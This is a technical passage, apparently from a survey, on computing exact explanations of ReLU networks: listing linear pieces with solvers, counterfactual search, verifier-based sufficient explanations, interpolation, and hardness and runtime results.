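In the fourth run, only the impossible pattern (0, 1) is left. It would require both x − 0.3 = −s₁ and x − 0.6 = y₂. Because s₁ and y₂ cannot be negative, no x satisfies both equations, so the solver reports that the program has no solution.

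The explanation is complete when the program has no solution. Every input in R has an activation pattern, and any input whose pattern was not yet on the list would be a solution. The search must end because the number of patterns is finite. If someone stops it early, every piece found so far is still exact, but the pieces may not cover all of R.

The solver can avoid testing all 2^N patterns because fixing one unit can settle others. In the example, fixing z₂ = 1 forces x to be at least 0.6, which also settles z₁. The choice of R can settle some units in advance too. If R ran from 0.4 to 1, the unit with threshold 0.3 would always be on, and only the other unit would be undetermined. The next section covers how much this helps with larger networks.

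The solver works with a precision of 10⁻⁸, so it may accept a solution that violates a constraint by less than that. If the two thresholds were 0.3 and 0.300000001, for example, the impossible pattern in which a value passes the higher threshold but not the lower one would violate a constraint by only 10⁻⁹, and the solver might put it on the list. Dethise and Canini call such errors essentially negligible. That seems fair for a map that people look at, since such a spurious region is far too thin to see. The solver's use of rounded numbers is still a reason not to treat the final "no solution" as a strict mathematical proof.

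### From a pattern to a formula and a region

With a pattern in hand, the algebra goes through the network layer by layer. Dethise and Canini keep a row of weights and a constant for each unit, which express its output directly in terms of the network's inputs. For a unit that is off, these are all zero. For a unit that is on, they come from multiplying its own weights by the rows of the previous layer and adding up:

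- ŵ(unit) = Σ W(unit, j) · ŵ(j), summed over the units j of the previous layer;
- b̂(unit) = Σ W(unit, j) · b̂(j) + b(unit).

For the pattern (1, 0) in the example network, the first unit has weight 1 and constant −0.3, and the second has weight 0 and constant 0. The output therefore has weight 2·1 − 5·0 = 2 and constant 2·(−0.3) − 5·0 − 0.1 = −0.7, which gives the piece 2x − 0.7.

The pattern also determines where the piece applies. The weighted sum must be at least 0 for each unit that is on and at most 0 for each unit that is off. Once the rows above have replaced the outputs of earlier layers, these sums are linear in the network's inputs, so each unit contributes one linear inequality. Together with the inequalities for R, they define a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents.

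A small network from Preto and Finger (2025), in *Regional, Lattice and Logical Representations of Neural Networks*, shows this with two features, each between 0 and 1. Its two hidden units have the weighted sums (4/3)x₁ − x₂ and x₁ − x₂ + 1/2. At the input (1/8, 1/2) these are −1/3 and 1/8, so the first unit is off and the second is on. The output is then the second unit's output plus 1/2, and the last layer cuts off anything below 0 or above 1. The piece is x₁ − x₂ + 1, and it holds where three conditions are met:

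- (4/3)x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, because the first unit is off;
- x₁ − x₂ + 1/2 ≥ 0, because the second is on;
- 0 ≤ x₁ − x₂ + 1 ≤ 1, because the last layer cuts nothing off.

The third condition is redundant because it follows from the other two and the ranges of the features. The remaining constraints define a four-sided region with corners at (0, 0), (0, 1/2), (1/2, 1) and (3/4, 1), which covers a quarter of the square. Dethise and Canini remove redundant inequalities in a similar way, by computing the corners of each polytope and keeping only the sides they define.

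Preto and Finger's own algorithm also produces a list of pieces that covers all inputs between 0 and 1. It splits the inputs according to whether a unit is on or off, substitutes the result into what follows, and continues inside each part. They chose this recursive design because it allows a straightforward proof by induction that the list is correct.

If the list satisfies a further technical condition, they can also turn it into a single formula made of maxima and minima. For the example network used throughout, this formula is

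f(x) = min(2.3 − 3x, max(−0.1, 2x − 0.7)).

The formula is complete and exact on [0, 1] without referring to any region. When a list of pieces fails the condition, some regions must first be split further, so building a formula without regions may require a longer list.

### Weights for comparing features

Dethise and Canini rank the features using the scaled weights from the first section. A feature with coefficient w and a range from a to b has the weight w(b − a).

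Sotoudeh and Thakur's loan example in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* shows why the scaling matters. Their small network takes a person's age in years and income in thousands of dollars. One of its outputs is an approval score, ReLU(−1.7·age + 1.0·income + 3). Where the ReLU is active, age has the larger coefficient in magnitude. But if R covers ages from 20 to 30 and incomes from 30 to 50, the scaled weights are −17 for age and 20 for income, so income ranks first.

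The ranking depends on R as well as on the network. If incomes ran only from 30 to 40, the weight of income would be 10 and age would rank first again, even though the linear function would be the same. Two people who have the same exact piece but use different ranges can therefore disagree about which feature matters more and both be correct. An explanation that gives the weights should also state the ranges used to compute them.

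For features with no natural limits, Dethise and Canini use a range of several standard deviations on either side of the mean, estimated from data. The number of standard deviations is the same for every feature, so it doesn't affect the ranking, and the weight simplifies to the coefficient times the standard deviation. This works well for features with roughly bell-shaped distributions. But a few very rich people can inflate the standard deviation of income, which gives income a larger weight than its usual variation justifies.

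To rank features over the whole of R, they average the weights of all pieces in proportion to the volume of each region. For the example network, the average is 0.3·0 + 0.3·2 + 0.4·(−3) = −0.6. Positive and negative weights cancel in this average. If a network's output rose by some amount across half the range and fell by the same amount across the other half, the feature's average weight would be 0, as if the network ignored it. Each piece would still be exact, but the average would mislead anyone who read it as a measure of importance.

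### Classifiers that end in softmax

To explain a classifier, Dethise and Canini apply the procedure to the scores before softmax converts them to probabilities. They add variables that record which class has the highest score and include these variables when they block a solution. The solver then returns each possible pair of an activation pattern and a winning class. If two classes win in different parts of one linear piece, the piece splits where their scores are equal. Treating acceptance as a class in the example network would split the middle piece at x = 0.35.

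Softmax never changes the order of the scores, so the map of winning classes is exact. Applying softmax to the exact scores gives the probabilities at any given input, but a feature's effect on a probability has no fixed weight. Suppose one class has the score x, so the weight of x is always 1, and the other class has the score 0. Raising x from 0 to 1 lifts the first class's probability from 50% to 73%, while raising x from 4 to 5 lifts that probability only from 98.2% to 99.3%.

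Dethise and Canini can also explain the gap between the two highest-scoring classes. They subtract the runner-up's linear function from the winner's, and the resulting weights show which features favour the winner. These weights have an exact meaning in terms of probabilities, since the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities.

### Collecting pieces without a full search

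Explaining a single input does not require the search. Running the network on that input shows which units are on, and the algebra above then gives the linear piece and its region. OpenBox (Chu et al., 2018) works this way. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz et al., 2025) describes it as converting the network into an equivalent set of local linear classifiers, from which one can read the features that dominate each prediction. For x = 0.5 in the example network, the result is 2x − 0.7 on the interval from 0.3 to 0.6. Every other input in that interval gets the same function, and repeated runs agree because the method uses no random sampling. But the result does not show that the score falls once x exceeds 0.6. Dethise and Canini say their method adds completeness, among other things, to approaches of this kind.

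One remedy is to collect the pieces of many inputs into a decision tree, as Monke and colleagues do in RENTT (Runtime Efficient Network to Tree Transformation). Each level of the tree tests whether one unit's weighted sum, written in terms of the network's inputs, is positive. A path from the root to a leaf therefore gives an activation pattern, and the leaf holds the linear function for that pattern. If the network ends in a function with no linear pieces, such as softmax, RENTT applies that function to the leaf's result.

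In theory, the full tree is equivalent to the network, so it is both complete and exact. But it would have a branch for every conceivable pattern, which is far too many to build. Monke and colleagues' algorithm therefore builds only the branches that at least one training example follows. They say the tree is still mathematically equivalent to the network, and they found that its outputs matched the network's up to machine precision. This shows that the tree is exact on the branches it has, but not that it is complete, because a new input may have a pattern that no training example had. If all the training examples for the example network were below 0.6, the tree would have no leaf for the falling piece. Monke and colleagues note that one can add missing branches later, but someone first has to come across an input that needs them.

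The tests in these trees usually combine many features, so Monke and colleagues also use the linear functions at the leaves to derive feature importance scores for a single decision, a region or a whole dataset. They call these scores ground truth but acknowledge that people interpret "importance" differently. The scores are exact for the interpretation that Monke and colleagues chose, much as Dethise and Canini's weights are exact for a chosen range.

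### Following a line

Sotoudeh and Thakur get both properties without a solver by restricting R to a line segment. Their method, ExactLine, follows the segment through the network one layer at a time and marks the points where units switch on or off. Along a straight segment, a weighted sum changes at a constant rate, so its values at the two ends determine where it crosses zero. The crossings divide the segment into parts on which the layer is linear, so each part is still straight when it reaches the next layer, where the same step works.

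In their loan example, a 20-year-old who earns $30,000 expects their income to rise steadily to $50,000 by age 30. The weighted sum behind the approval score rises from −1 to 2 over that period, so it crosses zero after a third of the time. The network's other output is an extra premium, ReLU(2·age − 1.3·income + 3). Its weighted sum falls from 4 to −2 and crosses zero after two thirds of the time. The approval score is therefore zero until the age of about 23 years and 4 months and then rises, while the premium falls until about 26 years and 8 months and then stays at zero. Both outputs follow straight lines between these points, so the two ages, together with the outputs at those ages and at 20 and 30, are enough to reconstruct both outputs at every moment.

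Restricting the analysis to a line keeps the computation small, because a segment can only split into shorter segments, whereas a region with many dimensions can break into a huge number of differently shaped parts. However, the explanation covers only people whose age and income lie exactly on the line. Sotoudeh and Thakur also drew many lines across the input space of an aircraft collision-avoidance network to form a grid. The grid is much denser than a set of sample points, but it still provides no guarantee about the gaps between the lines.

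Integrated gradients requires only the line between a baseline and the input, since its scores come from the network's average slope along that line. People usually approximate this average from evenly spaced points. For the example network with baseline 0 and input 1, the slopes at 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 are 0, 0, 2 and −3, which gives x a score of −0.25. ExactLine finds the stretches where the slope is constant, so Sotoudeh and Thakur can replace the approximation with an exact sum, here −0.6.

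### Using all the pieces to find the nearest reversal

A counterfactual explanation is an input similar to the given one for which the decision would be different. People who have been refused a loan would usually like the nearest one, since it asks the least of them. Villani, Albini and colleagues, in *PICE*, present an algorithm that provably finds it. (The name stands for Polyhedral-complex Informed Counterfactual Explanations.)

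PICE first lists all the linear pieces. It sets the state of one unit at a time and abandons a partial pattern as soon as no input can produce it. If the example network's layer had ten more units, ruling out the one impossible combination of the current two would eliminate 1,024 patterns. PICE then cuts each piece where the decision changes, so that every part has a single decision. Finally, it computes the distance from the given input to each part with the desired decision and picks the closest point in the closest part.

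In the example network, the cuts at 0.35 and 23/30 (about 0.767) divide the three pieces into five parts. The network accepts applicants in two of these parts, from 0.35 to 0.6 and from 0.6 to 23/30. An applicant with x = 0.2 is 0.15 away from the first accepted part and 0.4 away from the second, so the nearest accepted value is 0.35. For an applicant with x = 0.9, the nearest accepted value is about 0.767, so this applicant would have to lower x.

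A counterfactual is the nearest one only if no closer input reverses the decision, so PICE needs completeness as well as exactness. Villani and colleagues also offer a fast variant that examines only the pieces containing randomly sampled points around the given input. Any reversal it finds is real, but a piece that no sample hit may contain a nearer one. They compared the two methods on 1,000 refused cases from Adult, a dataset about people's incomes, using a network with three layers of seven units. The average distance to the counterfactual was 0.064 with the full list of pieces and 0.51 with the fast variant, about eight times as far. When they examined only pieces that contained real data points, the average distance was again 0.064, which suggests that these included the relevant pieces for this network.

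An exact answer also has a practical drawback. The nearest counterfactual lies right on the boundary, where the smallest shortfall means another refusal, and in the example a score of exactly zero is not yet positive. Villani and colleagues therefore allow the change to go somewhat further in the same direction. With an extra 10%, the applicant at 0.2 would aim for 0.365. They can also restrict the search to changes a person could make by adding linear constraints to R.

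### Freeing one feature at a time

The remaining methods look for a sufficient explanation of the decision on one input. They are incomplete by design, since they do not try to list everything that leads to that decision.

*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) builds such conditions by testing features one at a time with a verifier. The user chooses a distance ε by which features may vary. For each feature, in some order, the verifier checks whether the decision would stay the same if that feature and all those already freed could vary by up to ε while the rest kept their values. If the verifier proves that it would, the feature is freed. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the feature becomes part of the explanation, and the counterexample shows the user one way to reverse the decision.

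The three-feature network from the first section is small enough to do this by hand. It predicts class 1 if and only if 6x₁ + 5x₃ ≥ 4x₂, where each feature lies between 0 and 4. For the input (1, 1, 3), let ε be 3, so that a free feature can take any value in its range:

1. Free x₁. The left side is then at least 15 and the right side is 4, so the class stays the same and x₁ remains free.
2. Free x₂ as well. At x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 4, the left side is 15 and the right side is 16, so the class changes. The explanation must include x₂ = 1.
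3. Free x₃ along with x₁. If both are 0, the left side is 0 and the right side is 4, so the explanation must also include x₃ = 3.

The explanation is that x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 3 guarantee class 1. A different order gives a different result:

| Order | Feature left free | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | x₁ | x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 3 |
| x₂, x₁, x₃ | x₂ | x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 3 |
| x₃, x₁, x₂ | x₃ | x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 |

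All three are exact, and none contains a redundant feature. A person who sees only the first might wrongly conclude that x₁ has no influence on the decision.

Wu and colleagues measure how much the network's confidence changes when they alter each feature alone, and they free the features with the smallest effect first. On images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels, this gave explanations of 181 pixels on average, compared with 294 for a random order. They call these explanations optimal in the sense that no remaining feature can also be freed, but a different set with fewer features may exist.

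The choice of ε matters at least as much. With ε = 1 in the three-feature example, the left side is never below 10 and the right side never above 8, so all three features can vary together and the explanation is empty. This explanation is correct for the small neighbourhood but gives no reason for the decision. A larger ε yields a stronger guarantee but leaves more features in the explanation. Wu and colleagues suggest showing users how the explanation changes with ε and letting them pick the value that suits their application.

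Wu and colleagues prove that the explanation is exact as long as the verifier never confirms something false, even if the verifier is incomplete in the verification sense, meaning that it sometimes cannot decide. When it cannot decide, VeriX keeps the feature in the explanation, so the explanation may be longer than necessary but is not false. With a faster verifier that often cannot decide, the average explanation size for the digit images rose from 181 pixels to 331.

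### Extracting a condition from a proof

An explanation built from fixed feature values cannot express how features trade off against each other. Labbaf and colleagues address this limitation with Craig interpolation, a technique from logic. Given two sets of statements that contradict each other, a Craig interpolant is a statement that follows from the first set, contradicts the second, and uses only variables that appear in both.

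An explanation of why a network assigns an input to class c can be computed as an interpolant of two sets of constraints. The first set fixes every feature at its value for that input. The second describes the network and the permitted feature ranges, and adds that the predicted class is not c. The sets contradict each other because the network does assign the input to c. They share only the input features, so an interpolant is a condition on those features and involves no hidden units. It follows from the first set, so it holds for the given input. It also guarantees class c, because no input that satisfies it can satisfy the second set.

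The solver derives the interpolant from its proof of the contradiction. In the three-feature network, whose hidden units are u = ReLU(2x₁ + x₃) and v = ReLU(−x₁ + x₂ − x₃), the proof for the input (1, 1, 3) could start from the other class's requirement that u < 4v. Since u is never negative, v would have to be positive, which requires x₂ > x₁ + x₃. This contradicts the input, where x₂ is 1 and x₁ + x₃ is 4. The proof uses only the fact that x₁ + x₃ ≥ x₂ for this input, so this inequality is an interpolant. It covers 83% of all possible inputs.

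A proof that also used the upper limit of 4 on x₂ could instead produce x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4, the condition given in the first section, which covers only half. The full rule, 6x₁ + 5x₃ ≥ 4x₂, is also an interpolant, and no interpolant covers more. All three interpolants are exact. The proof and the interpolation algorithm determine which one the solver returns.

Labbaf and colleagues compared five such algorithms. On a network that predicts heart attack risk from 13 features, the most cautious algorithm returned the original feature values. The other four loosened all or nearly all of the features. Three of them needed 51 inequalities on average, and the one designed to find the broadest conditions needed 198. On handwritten digits, the broadest conditions contained more than 67,000 inequalities, too many for a person to read.

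Many of these inequalities are unnecessary. Labbaf and colleagues can remove any inequality whose absence leaves the contradiction intact. For one of the algorithms, doing this exhaustively on the heart attack network cut the average from 51 inequalities to about 4. The shorter condition covers every input the longer one did, and possibly more, because removing an inequality can only loosen the condition. However, the shorter condition took a few hundred times as long to compute, and on the larger networks exhaustive removal did not finish within the time limit.

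In principle, the blocking idea from the beginning of this section could make such conditions complete for a class. Labbaf and colleagues point out that space explanations can be merged, and a merged condition is still exact. The solver could then search for an input that belongs to the class but satisfies none of the conditions found so far. After x₁ + x₃ ≥ x₂ in the three-feature network, it might return (1, 3, 1.5), which is in class 1 although x₁ + x₃ is 2.5 and x₂ is 3. That input would be the starting point for another interpolant. If the solver found no further input, the merged condition would be the full classification rule, but it might be too long to read.

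## Proven hardness and measured limits of scale

A complete list of linear pieces is useful only if it is short enough to compute. For a network with one hidden layer, geometry limits its length. If the layer has n units and the network has m input features, the number of pieces is at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m),

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j units out of n.

### How many pieces a network can have

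Each unit switches on or off where its weighted sum is zero. With one feature, this happens at a point. Since n points cut a line into n + 1 parts, the example network with two units has three pieces. With two features, each unit switches along a straight line. One line cuts the plane into two parts, and a second makes up to four. A third line crosses the other two at up to two points, which divide it into up to three stretches. Each stretch cuts one existing part in two, so three lines make up to seven parts. The same counting with more features gives the formula.

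For 50 units and two features, the limit is 1 + 50 + 1,225 = 1,276 pieces. For 50 units and 13 features, the shape of the heart attack network that Labbaf and colleagues explain, it is about 5.3 × 10¹¹. A program that listed a thousand pieces per second would need almost 17 years to list that many.

Two-dimensional slices are tractable because fixing the other 11 features brings the limit back down to 1,276 pieces. The 13 features form 78 pairs, so slicing through one patient's record along every pair gives at most about 100,000 pieces. But every input in these slices differs from the patient's record in at most two features, so a fault that occurs only when age, cholesterol and blood pressure all change together will not show in any of them. Repeating the slices for other values of the fixed features quickly becomes impractical, because ten values for each of the 11 would require 10¹¹ slices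 for a single pair.

Deeper networks can have far more pieces per unit. The function 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Feeding its output into another copy doubles the number of pieces. Ten copies in a row use 20 units and have 1,024 pieces, while a single layer of 20 units with one input has at most 21.

Networks in practice seem to stay far from such extremes. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved a limit on the average number of patterns in networks with random initial weights. This limit grows roughly as the total number of units raised to the power m, whatever the depth. In their experiments, the number of patterns stayed on this scale during training. The limit helps with slices, where m is 2, but much less with 13 features, because the number of features is in the exponent.

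An example from Dethise and Canini shows how far practice can fall below the worst case. Pensieve, a network that chooses the quality of a video stream, has 25 features and two hidden layers of 768 and 128 units. On a two-dimensional slice, the first layer could create up to 295,297 parts, and the second could cut each into up to 8,257, for a total of about 2.4 billion patterns. Yet all of Dethise and Canini's examples took between a few seconds and a few minutes. Their solver finds one pattern at a time, so it cannot have gone through billions in that time. They attribute the low number of patterns to networks having more parameters than needed, but do not report the number.

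There is probably no quick general way to find out in advance how long the list of linear pieces will be. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* that counting the pieces is intractable in general, even with one hidden layer. With two or more, even a good estimate is hard to compute. This fits Dethise and Canini's observation that explanation times varied widely between networks of similar complexity, and that network size predicted those times poorly.

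### The difficulty of finding a short explanation

Someone who can do without the full list might settle for one short sufficient explanation, but even checking a proposed one can be hard. To see why, take three features a, b and c that are each 0 or 1, and the logical formula "(a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c)". Two ReLU units can test its two brackets:

- ReLU(1 − a − b − c) outputs 1 if the first bracket is false and 0 otherwise;
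- ReLU(a + b − c − 1) does the same for the second bracket.

If a network's score is 0.5 minus both outputs, the score is positive exactly when the formula is true. Suppose the network accepts positive scores, and someone claims that it rejects every input, so that a rejection needs no condition on any feature. Checking this claim means finding out whether any values of a, b and c make the formula true. With three features we can try all eight combinations, but the same construction turns a formula with hundreds of variables and brackets into a network with hundreds of units. A program that could always check such claims quickly could therefore solve the satisfiability problem quickly. That problem is NP-complete, and most computer scientists believe that no fast general method for it exists. (The argument also works for features that take any value between 0 and 1, if the score loses a further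 x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each feature x. This penalty is zero only at 0 and 1.)

Finding the smallest sufficient explanation is harder still. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) proved that, for neural networks, determining whether a given decision has a sufficient explanation with at most k features is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems probably remain hard even for a program that gets instant answers to satisfiability questions. Such a program could check any one set of features immediately, but there are about 10³⁹ ways to choose 20 pixels from a 784-pixel image.

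The same question is easy for a linear model. Suppose the score is 1.0 above the threshold, and letting each of the four features vary can lower it by at most 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6 respectively. These losses add up, so we can let features vary, starting with the smallest loss, as long as the total stays below 1.0. The first three can lower the score by at most 0.9 together, so the fourth feature alone is enough to explain the decision. Decision trees fall in between, as Barceló and colleagues found that the problem is NP-complete for them. Even when people can read a model, there may therefore be no quick way to find the shortest reason for its decision.

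Practical methods look for a minimal explanation, from which no feature can be removed, rather than the smallest one. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that finding the smallest would mean searching through exponentially many minimal explanations. Finding a minimal one takes only about one check per feature, though each check can be as hard as the satisfiability problem.

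Even an approximately smallest explanation is hard to find in general. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2021) proves that, for classifiers with d binary features, no fast algorithm can guarantee an explanation within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, for any α above 0, unless P = NP (that is, unless every NP problem has a fast algorithm). An explanation that lists all d features is always within a factor of d of the smallest if at least one feature is needed, so the theorem rules out any guarantee much better than this trivial one.

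A probabilistic guarantee, under which the decision only has to stay the same for, say, 95% of inputs, makes the exact problem harder. A program can refute an ordinary sufficient explanation with one counterexample, but refuting a probabilistic one requires establishing how common counterexamples are. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that this version is complete for NP^PP, a class that includes all of Σ₂ᵖ.

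If borderline cases do not matter, sampling removes the difficulty of counting and makes an explanation much easier to check. About 18,400 random inputs are enough to estimate a probability to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, no matter how many features there are. Sampling does not make the explanation easier to shorten, because the program still has to choose which features to include. Wäldchen and colleagues showed that their result on approximation holds even if no set of features is a borderline case.

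Explaining a whole model can be easier than explaining one decision. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024), Bassan, Amir and Katz compare features that are sufficient to determine the decision for one input with features that are sufficient for every input. They found the global problem easier for neural networks. The only minimal global set consists of all features that ever make a difference, so a program can test each feature separately, in any order. However, the global answer is less informative. In the three-feature network from earlier sections, every feature matters for some input, so the global set contains all three, while the decision for the input (1, 1, 3) has explanations with only two.

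Bassan and colleagues (2026) extended this contrast to probabilistic explanations in *Unifying Formal Explanations*. They found fast algorithms with provable guarantees for computing several global versions, even for neural networks, but proved that computing much simplified local versions is still NP-hard.

These hardness results all concern the worst case. They rule out a method that is fast on every network, but not one that is fast on most networks people train. Only measurements can show how well the methods scale in practice.

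### Running times on small networks

Of the methods that list every piece, Dethise and Canini's has been applied to the largest reported networks, including Pensieve with 896 hidden units, but it reaches this size by using slices. PICE, the counterfactual method in the previous section, listed the pieces over all features of a network with only 21 hidden units. Dethise and Canini say that their method is not applicable to computer vision or language models, and that nothing limits how long the solver may take. They chose not to use parallel computing or special hardware, which could probably shorten their running times, but faster machines would not change how the number of pieces grows with the number of features.

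Explaining one decision at a time is much faster. Labbaf and colleagues extract a sufficient condition from a solver's proof. The table shows their average results with one of the five interpolation algorithms they compare.

| Network | Features | Hidden units | Classes | Time per explanation | Inequalities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack risk | 13 | 50 | 2 | 0.04 s | 51.0 |
| Obesity level | 15 | 40 | 7 | 0.30 s | 45.8 |
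| Handwritten digits | 784 | 200 | 10 | 10.12 s | 209.0 |

Describing a single linear piece takes one inequality per hidden unit, and describing the part of it where the network predicts a given class takes one more for each other class. That makes 51 inequalities for the heart network, 46 for the obesity network and 209 for the digit network, almost exactly the averages in the last column of the table. These conditions therefore probably cover no more than one linear piece each, which would also explain the speed. Running the network on the given input already determines the state of every unit, so the solver has little left to search.

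Removing every unnecessary inequality left the heart network's conditions with about 4 inequalities instead of 51, but raised the time per explanation from 0.04 to 16.77 seconds. A condition with fewer inequalities can extend into neighbouring pieces, so the solver has to rule out a change of class under activation patterns that the original input never produces. On the obesity network, this removal did not finish 50 explanations within two hours, so it needed more than 144 seconds per explanation on average. On the digit network, even a faster, less thorough way of removing inequalities did not finish in time with this algorithm.

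The number of features and the depth of the network affect the running time of some methods more than others. VeriX, which frees one feature at a time, queries the verifier once per feature, while interpolation needs only one solver call. Labbaf and colleagues enlarged digit images from 10 × 10 to 50 × 50 pixels and found that VeriX's running time rose steeply, while interpolation's stayed fairly stable. When they increased the number of hidden layers from one to four, interpolation slowed down more than VeriX did. They think this is because their solver, unlike VeriX's verifier, has no optimisations for neural networks.

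### Doing the same work faster

Since 2024, researchers have proposed several ways to extend sufficient explanations to larger networks. The methods below are all exact, so whatever the explanation guarantees is true of the network. None is designed to cover a whole analysis region. They differ in how they save time and in whether the explanation remains minimal.

Wu and colleagues' system, VeriX+, saves time mainly by testing features in batches. If the verifier can prove that half of the features may vary together without changing the decision, VeriX+ leaves them all out of the explanation at once. Otherwise it splits the batch and tries again. For a 784-pixel image, this takes two queries in the best case and, by their formula, 1,295 in the worst, compared with 784 when testing pixels one by one. VeriX+ also computes how far changing each pixel alone could lower the predicted class's score,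 and tests the pixels with the least effect first, which tends to make explanations smaller.

On one digit image, these changes cut the explanation from 187 to 137 pixels and the time from 635 to 51 seconds. For a traffic sign, the explanation shrank from 276 to 117 pixels and the time fell from 703 to 49 seconds. VeriX+ explanations remain exact and minimal as long as the verifier can answer every query. But according to *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026), VeriX and VeriX+ can compute minimal explanations only for networks with about 20 to 60 ReLU units. On larger networks, the explanations are still exact but may include unnecessary features.

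De Palma and colleagues' algorithm, FaVeX, also starts with batches but goes back to single features once a query about one feature fails. It reuses the verifier's earlier case distinctions and starts each search for a counterexample where the previous one ended. On a traffic-sign network with 20 ReLU units, FaVeX took 26 seconds on average, compared with 345 seconds for VeriX+'s batch strategy with the same verifier. The average explanation was the same size for both.

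### Giving up minimality

On large networks, the verifier often runs out of time before it can determine whether a feature may vary. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) address this by constructing a much smaller network for which any sufficient explanation is also sufficient for the original. If a candidate explanation is not sufficient for the smaller network, they gradually add detail to bring that network closer to the original.

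The three-feature network, for example, predicts class 1 when u ≥ 4v, where u = ReLU(2x₁ + x₃) and v = ReLU(−x₁ + x₂ − x₃). If we replace u with its lowest possible value, 0, the reduced network guarantees class 1 only where v = 0, or x₁ + x₃ ≥ x₂. This guarantee carries over to the full network, because a larger u can only favour class 1. At the input (1.5, 2, 1), however, an explanation from the reduced network must fix all three features, since freeing any one of them could make x₂ larger than x₁ + x₃. In the full network, fixing x₁ = 1.5 and x₂ = 2 is enough. The explanation from the reduced network is therefore exact but not minimal, and restoring u would allow x₃ to be dropped. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues, 2026) notes that this approach speeds up the individual queries but remains sensitive to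 the number of features.

FAME (Formal Abstract Minimal Explanation), a method by Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), also gives up strict minimality. It computes linear bounds on the network's scores and uses them to discard irrelevant features without having to choose an order for testing them. This is possible because the features' worst effects add up under linear bounds, which is also why short explanations of linear models are easy to find. If the bounds are loose, FAME may keep a feature that a complete verifier would have discarded. Boumazouza and colleagues therefore estimate how far each explanation could be from a minimal one by searching for counterexamples and optionally running VeriX+ on the remaining features. They report smaller explanations and shorter running times than VeriX+ on medium-sized to large networks.

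De Palma and colleagues make the verifier's limits part of the explanation itself. Their "verifier-optimal" explanations divide the features into three groups:

- invariants, which the verifier has proved can vary together without changing the decision;
- counterfactuals, for which it has found a change of decision;
- unknowns, for which it ran out of time.

When FaVeX tests further features, it lets the unknowns vary along with the invariants. This makes counterexamples easier to find, so the verifier spends less time on proof attempts that are unlikely to succeed. The largest network tested had about 230,000 ReLU units and 17 million parameters. Ordinary explanations of its decisions on digit images took almost four hours each, and the verifier found no counterexamples. Verifier-optimal explanations took 74 minutes and were almost the same size, with 457 pixels instead of 452, but 207 of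 those pixels were identified as counterfactuals.

| ReLU units | Allowed change per pixel | Average time | Pixels in explanation | Of which unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 21 s | 71 | – |
| 100 | 0.2 | 48 s | 83 | – |
| about 25,000 | 0.25 | 10 min | 255 | 94 |
| about 230,000 | 0.25 | 74 min | 457 | 249 |

These are FaVeX's results for digit images, with ordinary explanations for the two small networks and verifier-optimal ones for the two large ones. The last row averages only three images. De Palma and colleagues used large networks trained to make their robustness easier to prove, and an ordinary network of the same size might well take longer. Even with this advantage, an explanation with 457 of 784 pixels is too large to tell a person much. The counterfactual pixels are more informative, and for one digit De Palma and colleagues show that they point to a recognisable change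 in its shape.

The label "counterfactual" doesn't prove that a feature is necessary. De Palma and colleagues give an example with nine features, in which the ordinary method finds that fixing features 6, 7 and 9 guarantees the decision. The verifier-optimal method lists feature 7 as unknown and features 6, 8 and 9 as counterfactuals. Feature 8 is on the list only because the method let feature 7 vary at the same time. A reader could therefore overestimate how much the decision depends on feature 8.

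### Giving up coverage

Kolárik and colleagues save time by restricting where the explanation applies. They run the network on the given input, note which units are on, and fix some or all of the units in that state, so the solver has fewer cases to check. To keep the explanation exact for the original network, they add the conditions under which the fixed units stay in that state, and they prove that the result is still a sufficient condition.

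In the three-feature network, the input (1.5, 2, 1) turns u on and v off. With both units fixed in those states, the network always predicts class 1, so the explanation needs only the conditions that keep them there, 2x₁ + x₃ > 0 and x₁ + x₃ ≥ x₂. This explanation covers 83% of the input cube, while class 1 as a whole covers 91%. It misses the inputs that the network assigns to class 1 when v is on.

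Kolárik and colleagues tested networks with up to 14 layers for images and up to eight for medical data, with 50 units in each hidden layer. They allowed 5 to 15 minutes per explanation. With no units fixed and no other help, the solver never finished on networks with more than four layers. It did much better when it tried each unit's state at the given input first. It still had to consider the other state, so this ordering does not reduce coverage in principle. Fixing all units was usually fastest on the medical data and traffic signs, but ran out of time on some of the deeper networks for digits and photographs. A mixed strategy was more reliable. It searches for a similar input with a different class, then fixes every unit except those whose state differs between the two inputs. For the unfixed units, the solver again tries the state at the given input first.

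Surprisingly, the restriction did not make the explanations narrower in practice. On heart attack networks with one to four layers, every condition computed with the preferred search order but no fixed units lay inside the corresponding condition computed with all units fixed. Kolárik and colleagues suggest that the solver generalises more easily within a simpler region. Fixing all units confines an explanation to a single linear piece, so the conditions computed without fixing also had the weakness of covering no more than one piece. This agrees with the numbers of inequalities in Labbaf and colleagues' experiments. The finding applies to one fairly cautious interpolation algorithm. With broader ones, the two conditions often overlapped without either containing the other.

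The explanations can also take up tens or even hundreds of megabytes, compared with a few kilobytes for VeriX. Kolárik and colleagues reply that people do not have to read the formula, because a program can turn it into a picture within seconds. For a digit, the picture shows how far the pixels can darken while the network is still guaranteed to recognise the digit. But the picture is only one input that satisfies the formula, and formulas that differ greatly on other inputs could produce the same picture.

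## Measured errors of approximate explanations

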